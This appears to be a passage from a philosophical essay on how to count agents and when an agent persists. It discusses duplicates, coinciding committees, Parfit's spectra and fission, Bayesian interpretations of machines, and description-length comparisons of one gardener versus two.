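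The argument strongly supports the claim that Ann's attitudes differ from Bill's, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nobody else could have Ann's. On Lewis's account, Ann ascribes to herself the property of being a bear's target, and Bill ascribes to himself the property of being with someone who is a bear's target. This explains why they act differently, yet anyone could have either attitude. Valente acknowledges in a footnote that a fuller treatment would have to consider this alternative. If the forest were as symmetrical as the duplicates' garden, a second Ann would be curled up on the far side. The two Anns would have the same sort of reason to do the same thing, so their reasons would not require their attitudes to differ.

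Valente gives a parallel argument about time. Someone who has seen a film a hundred times always claps when the villain falls dead. She knows when it will happen, but she claps only when her thought changes from "he will soon fall" to "he has fallen". If people can have such thoughts only at the right moment, then even an agent who learns nothing new has a different profile from one moment to the next.

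### Agents who think only as "we"

Frege's way of telling agents apart depends on their having first-person singular thoughts. Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, describes a couple who do without such thoughts. Alfie and Bettie, who live about a hundred years from now, want to be so close that each thinks of "we" and never of "I". Implants connect their brains, so each can move the other's body as directly as their own and correct the other's beliefs without speaking. What one learns is available to both, and each has come to care about the other's welfare as much as their own.

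Suppose Bettie concludes that they don't need bread. Alfie knows the bread bin is empty, so she immediately corrects herself and decides that they should buy some. Alfie's body, which is in the shop, then walks to the right aisle. Perry and Lewis showed that an agent needs some indexical belief to act on its knowledge of the world, but "we" is also an indexical. Neither agent has to know whether it is Alfie or Bettie for the right body to move.

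Alfie and Bettie come very close to having the same profile, even on the weak reading. When either thinks "we need bread", the thought is about the same pair, so we can't distinguish them by whom their thoughts are about. Rovane's criterion counts them as one agent because they have a single body of attitudes to reconcile. Roelofs replies that they can still be two agents within a larger one if the states in each brain are more closely connected to one another than to those in the other brain. The implants may be slower than the brain's own fibres. Alfie may also jump to conclusions where Bettie checks, and each may find it harder to move the other's body than their own.

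But these are differences in what Alfie and Bettie can readily do, so the pair doesn't refute the thesis on either reading. If engineers removed the differences by making every connection equally fast and storing every memory in both brains, they would also remove most of the reason for counting two agents. Roelofs suggests that we might then wonder whether there was one point of view, realised twice. The duplicate gardeners match exactly but are clearly two agents, because nothing one of them knows can directly guide the other. Whether the states in two profiles can combine therefore seems to matter more than whether the profiles match.

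### Two committees with the same members

Someone who counts Alfie and Bettie as two can at least point to their two brains. Strohmaier considers coinciding groups, which are distinct groups with the same members at all times. He uses them to argue against the explanation view and for functionalism, which takes a group's internal states into account.

A philosophy department fills each of its committees by drawing five names from an urn and then putting them back. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five people. Since each committee consists only of those five people, Strohmaier's test counts whatever they do to anything outside the group as outward behaviour of both committees.

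If the teaching committee emails everyone a text about teaching methods, an interpreter may be able to tell from the signature which committee meant to send it. But if the teaching committee decides, as a prank, to hide alarm clocks that will go off during lectures, an observer sees only five people buying and hiding clocks. The interpreter can still appeal to how the committees are disposed to behave, since under threat of dismissal they would reveal which committee had planned the prank.

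Strohmaier's final version is meant to rule out even that. Under an odd university rule, each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin will decide what they intend. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if tails, the other. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist. They can't report their intentions afterwards, and they couldn't have reported them beforehand because the coin had not yet landed. But everyone at the meeting knows that each committee dissolved itself.

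A functionalist can use what happened in the meeting to tell which committee intended what. Strohmaier suggests, as one option among several, that an intention belongs to a group when it has the right causal connection to the group's representation of itself. The members think of the two committees separately and connect one intention with each, so there are two agents, each with its own intention. An interpreter limited to outward behaviour cannot tell which intention belongs to which committee.

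Strohmaier considers four replies:

- There is really only one group. But the teaching committee has duties that the other lacks, so by Leibniz's law they are two.
- There is no fact about which committee intended what. But all the members who were listening will give the same account.
- The committees had no intentions. But if ordinary committees that meet, reason and speak for themselves can't have intentions, few groups can.
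- The discussion at the meeting was itself outward behaviour. But then the explanation view hardly differs from functionalism.

A better reply appeals to dispositions. A woman who decides to ring her sister and dies a second later did intend to ring her, and we can explain this by what she would have done if she had lived. Similarly, if a clerical error had kept the committees in existence for another minute, each would have said that it had meant to end itself. Strohmaier excludes dispositions that can never show themselves, because he thinks that interpreters are concerned with patterns that could appear to them. A defender of the explanation view can reject this restriction. List and Pettit already allow a system's inner workings to be indirect evidence of how it would behave. The interpreter can therefore use the coin as evidence of what the committees would have said, and hold that the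 ascription is true because they would have said it. The drawback is that some facts about agents then depend on behaviour that nobody could ever have observed.

This reply seems to deal with the coin, but it doesn't explain why there are two agents. An interpreter could also treat the five people as one agent with two jobs, and that agent would have intended to give up both. Strohmaier is right that the committees are distinct groups because they have different duties, but one person can be both treasurer and secretary even though those jobs have different duties too.

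The committees also have different profiles, since one aims to improve teaching and the other to reach the public. But they have the same indexical intention however the coin lands. If it lands heads, each could say "we intend to end ourselves", and if it lands tails, "we intend to end the other committee". Their intentions differ only when we specify which committee each intends to end.

For a true match in beliefs, goals and capacities, suppose that a clerk sets up the teaching committee twice by mistake and the same five names come out of the urn both times. The two committees have the same task and have always reached the same decisions, but they keep separate minutes, which the members rely on because they remember past meetings badly. If someone altered one set of minutes, the five would act differently in one committee than in the other. On the causal-system view, this is a reason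 to count two agents, since each committee's past decisions guide only its own later ones. A defender of the explanation view can also argue for two agents by pointing to the difference in how the five would behave.

### Twins who don't mind which of them succeeds

The duplicates are two agents although they want the same things. But sometimes wanting the same thing seems to be what makes two people act as one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue about how the law should count AI agents, including copies of a language model. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong.

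If Betty doesn't care about her twin Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as separate agents and punish whichever one did wrong. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to what Betty did, or give Betty all her money so that a court can't seize it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that in this case the law should treat the twins as a single agent and punish both when either does wrong.

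The twins share a different goal in each case. In the first, each may want "that I succeed". On Lewis's account this is one indexical goal that both have, but it can make them rivals, as when two people each want to win the same race. In the second, both want Anna or Betty to succeed. They can state that goal without using "I", and it gives them a reason to help each other.

This is a sensible way to count agents when setting penalties. As a general account of agents, it has the same weakness as the causal test that counted a person and her helpful robot as one agent because they served one goal. Anna and Betty share a goal but have two sets of beliefs, so if a court warns only Anna that it will now punish both twins, Betty won't be deterred until somebody tells her.

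### Applying one profile twice

Of the four views, the causal-system view most easily accommodates agents with matching profiles, because it counts systems of interacting states, and two such systems can be exactly alike. On this view, there are two agents in the symmetrical garden, two in the ordinary case of Anna and Betty, and perhaps only one once the connections between Alfie and Bettie are as good as those within each brain. The rational-unity view gives similar answers for a different reason. Each duplicate is committed to consistency among her own attitudes, but not between hers and the other's. Ann and Bill can also remain two agents on this view, because people can agree about everything without being committed to reasoning from a single point of view. Rovane would count them as one if they took on that commitment.

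Pluralists must say whether they count agents by mental states or by the contents of those states. The duplicates have different states with the same contents, so a pluralist who counts by states finds at least two agents there, along with others that combine states from both women. Hedden's comparison with material objects leaves open whether two agents could have exactly the same states. Most universalists think that any given things make up only one further thing, but others hold that a statue and its clay are two things made of the same matter. A pluralist could take either side about agents, since the claim that every collection of states belongs to some agent doesn't settle whether it can belong to more than one.

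The explanation view can allow duplicates because it counts the things that have profiles, and an interpreter may need to ascribe the same profile twice. The symmetrical garden has two streams of behaviour, one on each side, and describing one gardener's beliefs and goals doesn't explain why anyone is planting roses on the other side. The view would find only one agent in the garden if it counted different profiles instead.

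The interpreter needs a reason to treat these as two agents' behaviour, since a single agent might have two bodies, or there might be only one gardener in a garden that loops back on itself. All three hypotheses fit everything that actually happens in the garden, but they differ on what would happen if something disturbed it, such as a stone rolling into one gardener's path. If there are two agents, that gardener would walk around the stone and the other would carry on, unaware of it unless she saw it or heard a shout. If one agent controls both bodies, what it learns through one can guide the other directly, so the second body might fetch a barrow to take the stone away. If there is one gardener in a looping garden, there would seem to be a stone on both sides.

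So the explanation view can count two agents with the same profile as two, because the behaviour it has to explain includes what they would do in circumstances that never arise. Its defenders also don't have to assume that each body has one agent, because they can use the stone to test whether information gained in one place can guide action in another. But that test is very close to the causal-system view's question of which mental states can combine. The two views still disagree about what makes the answer true, and they could count different numbers of agents if two agents passed information to each other so quickly and reliably that no disturbance would ever reveal a gap between them.

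## Whether an agent survives gradual change in its beliefs and goals

Suppose an agent has 100 beliefs and every day replaces the oldest one with a new one. It keeps 50 of its beliefs over any 50 days and none over 100 days. Suppose also that an agent at one time is the same as an agent at another if and only if they share at least 50 beliefs. By this rule, the agent of day 0 is the agent of day 50, and the agent of day 50 is the agent of day 100, but the agent of day 0 is not the agent of day 100. Identity is transitive, so these three results contradict each other.

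Any other minimum from 1 to 99 shared beliefs fails in the same way. Requiring all 100 makes the relation transitive, but then an agent ceases to exist whenever it learns something.

### Chains of connectedness

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposed a way round this problem for persons. It applies to agents too, since the psychological links he counted include beliefs, desires and intentions. He distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links between two times, as when you remember yesterday's breakfast, carry out an intention you formed last week, or still have a belief you had then. Parfit called it strong when the number of links across a day is at least half the number that hold across every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, because links are lost over the years. Continuity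 consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and it is transitive, because two chains that meet make one longer chain.

An agent that has 100 beliefs and replaces one of its original beliefs each night keeps 99 from one day to the next. This chain of overlapping beliefs makes the agent on day 100 continuous with the agent on day 0, although they have no beliefs in common. Such chains also solve a problem with Locke's account, on which a past act is yours only if you are conscious of having done it. Parfit couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning, but he had plainly done so, and overlapping psychological connections still link him to the person who put it on.

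Joseph Butler objected that memory can't explain identity, because we can remember only our own experiences, so memory presupposes that we are the same person. Parfit replied by defining quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. He imagined surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been, and Paul confirms that he saw it. A few such links don't make Jane the same person as Paul. But we can describe these links without first deciding who had the original experience, so using them to explain persistence isn't circular.

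David Lewis offered a different solution in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He treated a person as a collection of momentary stages that are all suitably related to one another, with no further stage that could be added. If mental connections fade over centuries, someone as old as Methuselah is many overlapping persons. With the threshold at 50 shared beliefs, our example contains agents that each last 51 days. A new one begins every day, so on day 100 there are 51 of them. Identity remains transitive because each agent is identical only with itself. A pluralist like Hedden could accept this result, but most people would think 51 agents is too many for one changing mind.

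Parfit's chains let a single agent change without limit, provided it changes gradually. An agent that replaces all its beliefs over 100 days survives, while one that makes the same replacements overnight does not. Parfit pointed out that a wooden ship can likewise survive fifty years of repairs that leave none of its original wood. But if an artist gradually repaints his self-portrait until it shows his father, he has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the two pictures may be more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly, which are stages of one insect. Small steps therefore guarantee survival for some kinds of thing but not others, and we need a further reason to think that agents survive gradual change as ships do.

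### Turning into Napoleon or Greta Garbo

Bernard Williams argued that a person could survive without any psychological continuity. Suppose a surgeon is about to cause you great pain. He tells you that during the operation he will erase your memories, give you apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and then make your character like Napoleon's. None of this seems a reason to stop dreading the pain, so it seems you would still be there to feel it.

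Parfit developed this into a range of possible operations that he called the Psychological Spectrum. They run from changing a few of your memories and making you slightly more bad-tempered to making you mentally just like Napoleon. Each operation differs only slightly from the next, so it is hard to believe that you would survive one and not the next. That suggests you would survive them all.

In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons instead replace some of your cells with exact duplicates. In the most extreme case, they destroy your whole body and build a replica. The same reasoning suggests you would survive this too. But the reasoning breaks down in the Combined Spectrum, where the new cells are increasingly like Greta Garbo's at age 30. After a mild operation, you might have her eyes and enjoy acting. At the far end, the surgeons destroy your body and make a replica of Garbo from new matter,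 and that replica is clearly not you.

So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, which no experiment could find, or in some of the cases it is neither true nor false that you survive. Parfit chose the second answer. He compared these cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again some years later with the same name and rules. If nothing in the rules settles whether it is the same club, the question is what Parfit called empty, meaning that we can know everything that happened without answering it.

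Many people cannot believe this about themselves, largely because they want to know whether they will feel the pain. It is easier to accept about agents. Suppose Ana has planned for years to breed a blue rose, and after the surgery someone in her body wants only to invade Russia. Williams gives a reason to think that Ana will feel whatever that person feels. It is much less clear that the agent who planned the rose still exists, or that this question must have a yes or no answer in intermediate cases.

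In these spectra, each patient has only one of the possible operations. If surgeons instead made small changes one after another, a day apart, a chain of links would connect Ana to the replica of Garbo. On Parfit's account, whether the chain would make them one person depends on what may cause the links. On the narrow version of his criterion, radical changes of character preserve continuity if people bring them about deliberately, or if they result from growing older or are a natural response to experience, but not if they come from tampering with the brain. On the widest version, the links may have any cause, so Ana could survive if she changed into the replica slowly enough.

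### When one agent becomes two

Chains cause a different problem when they branch. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) describes a version that Hedden uses. A woman called Pre steps into a machine that vaporises her body and creates two duplicates, Lefty and Righty, in separate cities. Each is strongly connected to Pre. If strong connection makes Pre identical to both, then Lefty and Righty are identical to each other. But they can't be, because Lefty can be asleep while Righty is awake.

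Parfit's criterion avoids the contradiction by requiring that continuity not branch, so neither duplicate is Pre. But if the machine had failed to produce Righty, Lefty would have been Pre, at least on versions of the criterion that allow continuity to have an unusual cause, even though Lefty's body and mind would have been the same. It is odd that Pre's survival should depend on what a machine does in another city.

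On Lewis's account, Lefty and Righty both existed before the division and shared all their stages until then. This keeps identity transitive and makes survival independent of the other duplicate. It also means that there were two agents with the same profile, who matched more closely than the gardeners in the symmetrical garden because they also shared every mental state. But nothing Pre did or could have done before the division would show that there were two of her.

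Parfit thought we should care less about identity, because what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause. In his Branch-Line Case, a scanner sends his blueprint to Mars, where a replica of him is made. The scanner doesn't destroy his body, but it fatally damages his heart. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to finish his book and look after his family. The replica is someone else, since it feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Even so, Parfit argued that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival.

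That is more plausible for some goals than for others. If Pre wants somebody to plant an orchard, two successors may be better than one. But if she wants to plant it herself, she has reason to ask whether either successor will be her.

### Following an agent through its history

There are at least three ways to extend the explanation view over time:

- *Matching*: an agent persists if it has the same profile at both times.
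- *Chaining*: an agent persists if a series of profiles connects the two times and each profile nearly matches the next.
- *Whole history*: an agent persists if the best explanation of everything that happens ascribes the earlier and later behaviour to one agent.

They give different answers in some familiar cases.

| What happens | Matching | Chaining | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Different agent | Same agent | Same agent |
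| Slow reversal of goals | Different agent | Same agent | Usually the same agent |
| Loss of capacities | Different agent | Same agent if each loss is small | Same agent if the rest of the profile still guides behaviour |
| Sudden replacement by an unlike agent | Different agent | Different agent | Different agent |
| Sudden replacement by an exact duplicate | Same agent | Same agent | Depends on what else we know |
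| Fission | Contradiction | Contradiction unless we forbid branching | One profile before, two after |

Requiring an agent's beliefs, goals and skills to match over time is too strict, since an agent would end as soon as it learned that it was raining. It is also too lenient, because two agents can have the same profile one after the other, just as they can at the same time. If a new gardener takes over from Ana and happens to have all her beliefs, goals and skills, the new gardener still isn't Ana.

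Chaining handles ordinary learning, but it makes an agent's survival depend on how fast the agent changes. Suppose Ana learns from a letter that her husband has been a spy throughout their marriage. In one afternoon, she revises most of what she believed about her friends, their money and the past twenty years. The chain may break, but it is much more natural to say that Ana is still the same agent and has learned something terrible. Her new beliefs make sense because of her old ones and what the letter said.

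The whole-history criterion allows for this. It also sensibly counts the gardener who loves roses in spring and tears them out in winter as one agent. In December she knows which stakes are rotten and where she buried the water pipe in April. If we posited a new agent, we would have to explain how it got this knowledge, and since her feelings changed a little every week, we would have no good way to decide when it arrived.

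Losing capacities is similar. A gardener who can no longer use her hands after a stroke may still want the roses she wanted before, and ask a neighbour to plant them where she had planned. The stroke explains why she acts differently. If it also destroyed her memories and left her with no settled aims, less of her earlier profile would help to explain her later behaviour, and the case for calling her the same agent would be weaker.

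A duplicate that replaces an agent may behave just as the agent did. We can test for a replacement by using a difference between them, as we used the stone to distinguish the two gardeners in the symmetrical garden. Suppose somebody tells Ana at midnight, after the duplicate was made but before the exchange, that frost is coming. If the gardener who turns up in the morning knows about the frost without anyone having told her again, information has passed from the midnight gardener to the morning one. If she doesn't know, that is some evidence of a replacement, but Ana might have forgotten, so we would need more than one such test.

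Whether we find one agent or two can also depend on how much history we explain at a time. The best explanation of January to June might involve one agent, and so might the best explanation of June to December, while the best explanation of the whole year involves two. If we accepted all three answers, transitivity would fail again. To avoid this, we need to choose one explanation of the entire history and use it to decide every question of identity. The drawback is that later events can change our verdict about earlier ones. Fission remains difficult even then, because an explanation with one profile before the division and two afterwards doesn't settle which of the later agents, if either, is the earlier one.

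### Reading one machine over time

For beliefs, there is an exact condition for one explanation to cover an agent's whole history. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that changes its internal state whenever it receives an input. An interpreter assigns each state a belief, which consists of probabilities for hypotheses about the world. The interpretation is consistent only if the belief assigned to each new state equals the one that Bayes' theorem requires, given the old belief and the input. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) state this condition most simply, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

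If *b* is the old belief, *b*′ the new one and *s* the input, then for every hypothesis *h*,

b′(h) = b(h) P(s | h) / Σₖ b(k) P(s | k)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Here *h* doesn't change over time. If the machine takes the world to be changing, the update must allow for that as well.

Suppose we read a machine's initial state as giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and the machine then receives evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so we must read the new state as 0.75. If we read it as 0.2, our interpretation is inconsistent.

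One of the 2021 examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores only how many more of one it has received than of the other. Virgo and colleagues interpret it as inferring which of two biases a coin has. Say that the coin lands heads three times in four if it has one bias and one time in four if it has the other, and that the machine starts at zero with both equally likely. If it has seen *n* more heads than tails, its probability for the first bias should be

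3ⁿ / (1 + 3ⁿ)

This is 0.5 when *n* is 0, 0.75 when *n* is 1, and 0.9 when *n* is 2. The machine's beliefs can change greatly as the count rises, but a single interpretation covers them all. The consistency condition therefore works better than a limit on how much may change in a day. One decisive piece of evidence can overturn a hundred beliefs, and the same interpretation still holds if those were the right ones to overturn.

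The condition does rule out some changes. Suppose someone swaps the machine overnight for one whose count is −1. In the morning we read its state as 0.25 instead of 0.75, though no evidence came in. That break is a reason to posit a new agent, or at least to suspect outside interference. If the new machine had the same count as the old one, the swap would produce no break.

But an inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the interpretation, and the agent itself may not have changed. If we suppose instead that heads are four times as likely when the hypothesis is false, a count of 1 does represent 0.2, a count of −1 represents 0.8, and every step obeys Bayes' theorem again. Virgo and colleagues stress that one machine may have several consistent interpretations, and that we can't determine which is correct from its internal dynamics. A consistent interpretation can also attribute false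 beliefs to the machine, since consistency depends on how the machine changes and not on what the world is like.

Some consistent interpretations tell us nothing about the system they describe. The 2025 paper gives the example of a doorstop, which we can interpret as always believing that the door is somewhere within the range a doorstop allows. The doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine has more interesting interpretations only if some changes of state are impossible. If any input could send the machine from any state to any other, none of its states could mean very much.

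### Forgetting

Strict Bayesian updating does not allow forgetting, which real agents do constantly. Virgo and colleagues relax the condition in a version that uses possibilities instead of probabilities. In this version, a belief is a set of states the world might be in. When new information arrives, the agent may keep possibilities that it could have ruled out, but it may not rule out any that remain open.

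Suppose Ana knows that a mole is under one of four rose beds, and then learns that it isn't under the first. She should now suspect only the other three. She is still consistent in this sense if she forgets what she learned and goes back to suspecting all four, but not if she becomes certain that the mole is under the second bed, because nothing has ruled out the third or fourth.

This is a sensible concession, but some forgetful agents need a larger one. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system behaves optimally for some combination of beliefs and goal, it will later behave optimally for a suitably updated version of that combination. This holds when the system can follow any policy, but can fail when its memory is limited. It fails for the absent-minded driver, because no beliefs we could attribute to him would update in the required way as he drives. He is obviously the same driver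 at both junctions, so consistent updating can't be necessary for an agent to persist and is better treated as good evidence of persistence.

### Changing goals

Evidence can change what an agent wants as a means to something else. If Ana wants a spade only because she wants to plant roses, and she learns that the ground is soft enough to dig by hand, she will stop wanting the spade. Her basic goal hasn't changed, and her new belief explains why she no longer wants the spade. But if she wants roses for their own sake, updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem could never require her to stop wanting them.

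Virgo and colleagues make this difference explicit by mapping a machine's states to goals as well as to beliefs, and requiring only the belief map to be consistent over time. An interpreter may therefore say that the machine wants one thing in one state and the opposite in the next. To count as successful by its own standards, the machine only has to believe at each moment that its current goal is satisfied. This allows goals to change but gives no reason to think that the earlier and later goals belong to one agent.

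Treating beliefs and goals together doesn't supply the missing rule. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the system aims for some success to happen at least once, and the update preserves that aim. Suppose a gardener wants at least one rose to flower in a bed she can't see, and there is a 90% chance that one already has. Watering would produce another flower if one has, but only replanting would produce a flower if none has. She should replant, because watering would help only if she already had what she wanted. Someone who didn't know that one flower was enough might think she had stopped believing her evidence. McGregor and colleagues therefore update the combination of belief and goal both on what the system has observed and on the assumption that success hasn't yet happened. We can judge whether the gardener's beliefs changed properly only if we hold her goal fixed.

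We can always explain an apparent change of goal as a single, more complicated goal that stayed the same. For example, we could say the gardener has always wanted roses in spring and bare soil in winter. But that would be a poor explanation if she signed a contract in May forbidding anyone to remove the roses for ten years, then paid a lawyer in December to get her out of it. In that case she has changed her mind about roses, and we need a reason to treat both goals as hers.

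One possible reason is that she wanted to change. Someone who dislikes opera may go every week in the hope of coming to love it, and if she does, she has changed in the way she set out to. Another possible reason is that she reconsidered her goals. On Rovane's view, if the gardener noticed that her love of roses conflicted with her concern for native plants, and gave up the roses to resolve the conflict, the change was part of her effort to be one agent. But many changes of goal, such as those that come with age, are neither planned nor reasoned. Parfit's narrow criterion allows for these because it counts their causes as normal.

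Although advertising is a normal cause of new desires and a brain tumour is not, either might leave the gardener's memories, skills and plans in place and working together. If what she knew before the change still guides what she does after it, that is a better reason to count her as the same agent than a normal cause would be.

The hardest case is one where only the goals change. Suppose a surgeon reverses all of Ana's basic goals overnight and leaves her beliefs and skills untouched. The person who wakes up uses Ana's knowledge of roses to destroy them. Judged by what carries over, she is Ana with new goals, but it would also be natural to say that something has taken Ana over. Whether she is still Ana may be what Parfit calls an empty question. Once we know which states survived and what the surgeon did, there may be nothing left to find out.

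### Whether rationality needs a lasting agent

If Hedden is right, we can judge whether an agent is rational without settling whether it survives gradual change in its beliefs and goals. As Podgorski sets it out, Hedden's time-slice rationality combines two claims. The first is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't directly depend on your attitudes at other times. The second is that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

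On this view, moving from 0.5 to 0.75 is rational because 0.75 fits the agent's present evidence, whatever the agent believed before. One of Hedden's main arguments for the view uses fission. To know what Lefty ought to believe, we seem to need only Lefty's present evidence, not an answer to whether Lefty is the same person as Pre. But a rule such as conditionalization, which ties an agent's new beliefs to its old ones, would require us to settle that question first.

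Podgorski replies that even if Hedden is right about which attitudes an agent should have at each moment, some requirements may apply only to what happens over a period. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it isn't moving at any instant. If a policeman orders you not to move, you can disobey him over a period of time but not at a single instant. Podgorski thinks rationality similarly governs processes such as reasoning.

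He supports this with a case about lightning. One woman gets some evidence and reasons from it to a new belief. In another world, a second woman gets the same evidence and starts the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through and she forgets it. Elsewhere, lightning puts a third woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through that reasoning, and she goes on to form the belief. The momentary states of the second and third women can together match those of the first, but only the first has formed a belief in response to evidence. This is a strong objection to judging reasoning one moment at a time.

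Podgorski's requirements apply to states that are causally connected in the right way. Those connections can vary in degree and can branch, so the requirements don't imply that rationality requires a single lasting agent. If Pre begins a calculation just before she enters the machine, Lefty and Righty might each finish it correctly. We can say that both reasoned well from where Pre left off without deciding whether either is Pre.

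Changes in goals are harder for Hedden's view to handle. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and never finishes a degree. The reviewer argues that she may be rational at every moment, since each day's choice of subject would be a way to get the degree she wants. Similarly, the gardener whose goal changes every midnight plants sensibly on odd days and digs sensibly on even ones, but achieves nothing. The reviewer suggests that such a person may be indecisive without being irrational. But indecision is a fault in someone who lasts longer than a day, so even this defence of Hedden relies on an agent that persists.

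### Deciding what one survives

On some accounts, people's beliefs about what they would survive are partly self-fulfilling. Kovacs argues in *Diachronic Self-making* that many overlapping things with different lifespans are present wherever you are, and that your beliefs about yourself help determine which of them you mean by "I". Suppose you enter a machine that destroys your body and creates a duplicate elsewhere. On this view, your belief about what happens to you is true either way, because "I" refers to something that includes the duplicate's later life if you think of this as travel, and to something that ends in the machine if you think of it as death.

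On Kovacs's view, the candidates exist and persist whatever you believe, and your beliefs only select which one you are. You can't select any candidate you like, however. If a man sincerely denies having committed a crime but hides from the police and feels that he owes the victims something, most of his beliefs about himself still fit someone who did it, and he is deceiving himself. He would be a different person from the criminal only if he disowned that past so completely that he might, for example, report the crime to the police as a witness.

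Kovacs's view gives a new answer about fission. Suppose a medical student divides in two, and one of the resulting people qualifies as a doctor while the other becomes an unsuccessful artist. Kovacs holds that if the student seriously planned to finish medical school, she survives as the doctor, because her beliefs about her future fit that person better. This is so even if she never knew that she would divide. The answer avoids a tie between the two people, but it makes which of them she is depend on events after the division, such as who passes the exams.

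People can also change their minds about what they survive. Suppose the gardener says in spring, "Whoever tears out these roses won't be me," and in winter says, "I planted these roses, and now I'm tearing them out." If both statements express settled beliefs about herself, Kovacs can count both as true, because "I" refers to a shorter-lived thing in spring and a longer-lived one in winter. But Kovacs's view also has the surprising implication that if she adds in winter that she used to be wrong about herself, she is mistaken, because her earlier belief was about the shorter-lived thing.

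Theodore Sider's example of Mitty shows another way to handle such disagreements. By day Mitty knows nothing of the superhero he becomes at night, but at night he remembers his days. Sider suggests that Daytime Mitty is the same person as Nighttime Mitty, but Nighttime Mitty is not the same person as Daytime Mitty. Numerical identity is symmetric, so sameness of person would have to be a looser relation between momentary stages. Kovacs prefers to keep lasting persons and let the reference of "I" shift.

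Self-conception is most plausible as a way of choosing between candidates when the other facts leave more than one. It can't explain what makes a mouse the same agent from one day to the next, because a mouse presumably has no beliefs about what it would survive. It also fits poorly with practices that usually depend on an agent's persistence, such as holding agents to their debts. If the gardener bought her roses on credit in spring and now sincerely believes that she came into existence in autumn, the nursery will still expect her to pay. Kovacs accepts that his view may require us to separate responsibility from identity, so that she could owe a debt that someone else incurred. The nursery could then collect, but only because the debt would no longer depend on her being the agent who signed for it.

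## How simplicity decides between one agent and several

We need two profiles to explain the rose garden as the work of two gardeners. Explaining it as the work of one gardener takes only one profile, but that profile has to be more complicated and may leave more of what happens unexplained. Each explanation is simpler in one respect, so a rule to prefer the simpler one doesn't help much.

Statisticians and computer scientists handle such trade-offs by measuring both kinds of complexity in the same unit. The description length of a hypothesis *H* together with some data *D* is

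L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Dennett's test for a real pattern in a noisy picture works this way. An event that has probability *p* according to the hypothesis takes −log₂ *p* bits to record. A fair coin landing heads takes one bit, something with a chance of one in eight takes three, and something the hypothesis makes certain takes none.

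Choosing the shortest total is the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis by Bayes' theorem, provided that we give each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to 2^−L(H). The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are then

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = 2^(total for H₂ − total for H₁)

so a lead of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. Bayes' theorem doesn't tell us to use this prior, though. We put the preference for short hypotheses in ourselves, and whether we are entitled to it is a separate matter.

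### The garden in bits

Suppose it takes 20 bits to state a gardener's beliefs, 10 to state her capacities, 10 for each goal, and 5 for the rule that ties roses to odd days and bare soil to even ones. These prices are invented. One gardener with two goals then costs

20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 55

and two gardeners with separate profiles cost

2 × (20 + 10 + 10) + 5 = 85

If the observer has only the roses to go on, both hypotheses fit perfectly, and the 30-bit advantage for one gardener, which is odds of a billion to one, comes entirely from the prior. Description length also can't distinguish a gardener who has one goal that depends on the date from a gardener whose goal changes every midnight, because we would describe both with the same two goals and the same rule.

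Now suppose the observer can see more. On an odd day somebody puts the hose away behind the shed, and the next day somebody spends half an hour looking for it. One gardener with an ordinary memory ought to have known where it was. If such a lapse has a chance of one in eight under the one-gardener hypothesis, each lapse adds 3 bits to that hypothesis's total. (Each day on which memory works should also add a little, which we can ignore here.) The lapses add nothing to the two-gardener total, since a second gardener who was never told about the hose wouldn't know where it was. After *n* lapses the totals are 55 + 3*n* for one gardener and 85 for two. They are equal at ten lapses, and each further lapse multiplies the odds in favor of two gardeners by eight. Other evidence could equally support the one-gardener hypothesis. If the even-day gardener walked straight to the hidden hose, the two-gardener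 total would need extra bits to account for a lucky guess or an unseen message.

A third hypothesis is that there is one gardener whose memory is partitioned, so that on odd days she can recall only odd days and on even days only even ones. If that rule takes 25 bits to state, the total is 80 bits, and this hypothesis predicts the lapses as well as the two-gardener hypothesis does.

| Lapses seen | One gardener | One gardener, partitioned memory | Two gardeners |
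|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| 8 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
| 9 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| 10 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| 20 | 115 | 80 | 85 |

From the ninth lapse the divided gardener has the shortest description, so with these bit counts the two-gardener hypothesis never comes first. Her lead of 5 bits should carry no weight, even though read literally it means odds of 32 to 1. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the gap stays at 5 bits however long the observer watches. The gap also depends on how we chose to encode the hypotheses. We used 10 bits to describe the second gardener's capacities, but if she has the same skills as the first, we could write "skills as before" in perhaps 2 bits. The two-gardener description would then be the shortest, at 77 bits.

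So after enough lapses, simplicity gives a good reason to reject the hypothesis of a single gardener with an ordinary memory. But it doesn't distinguish two agents from one divided agent in any way that matters.

### Agents and devices

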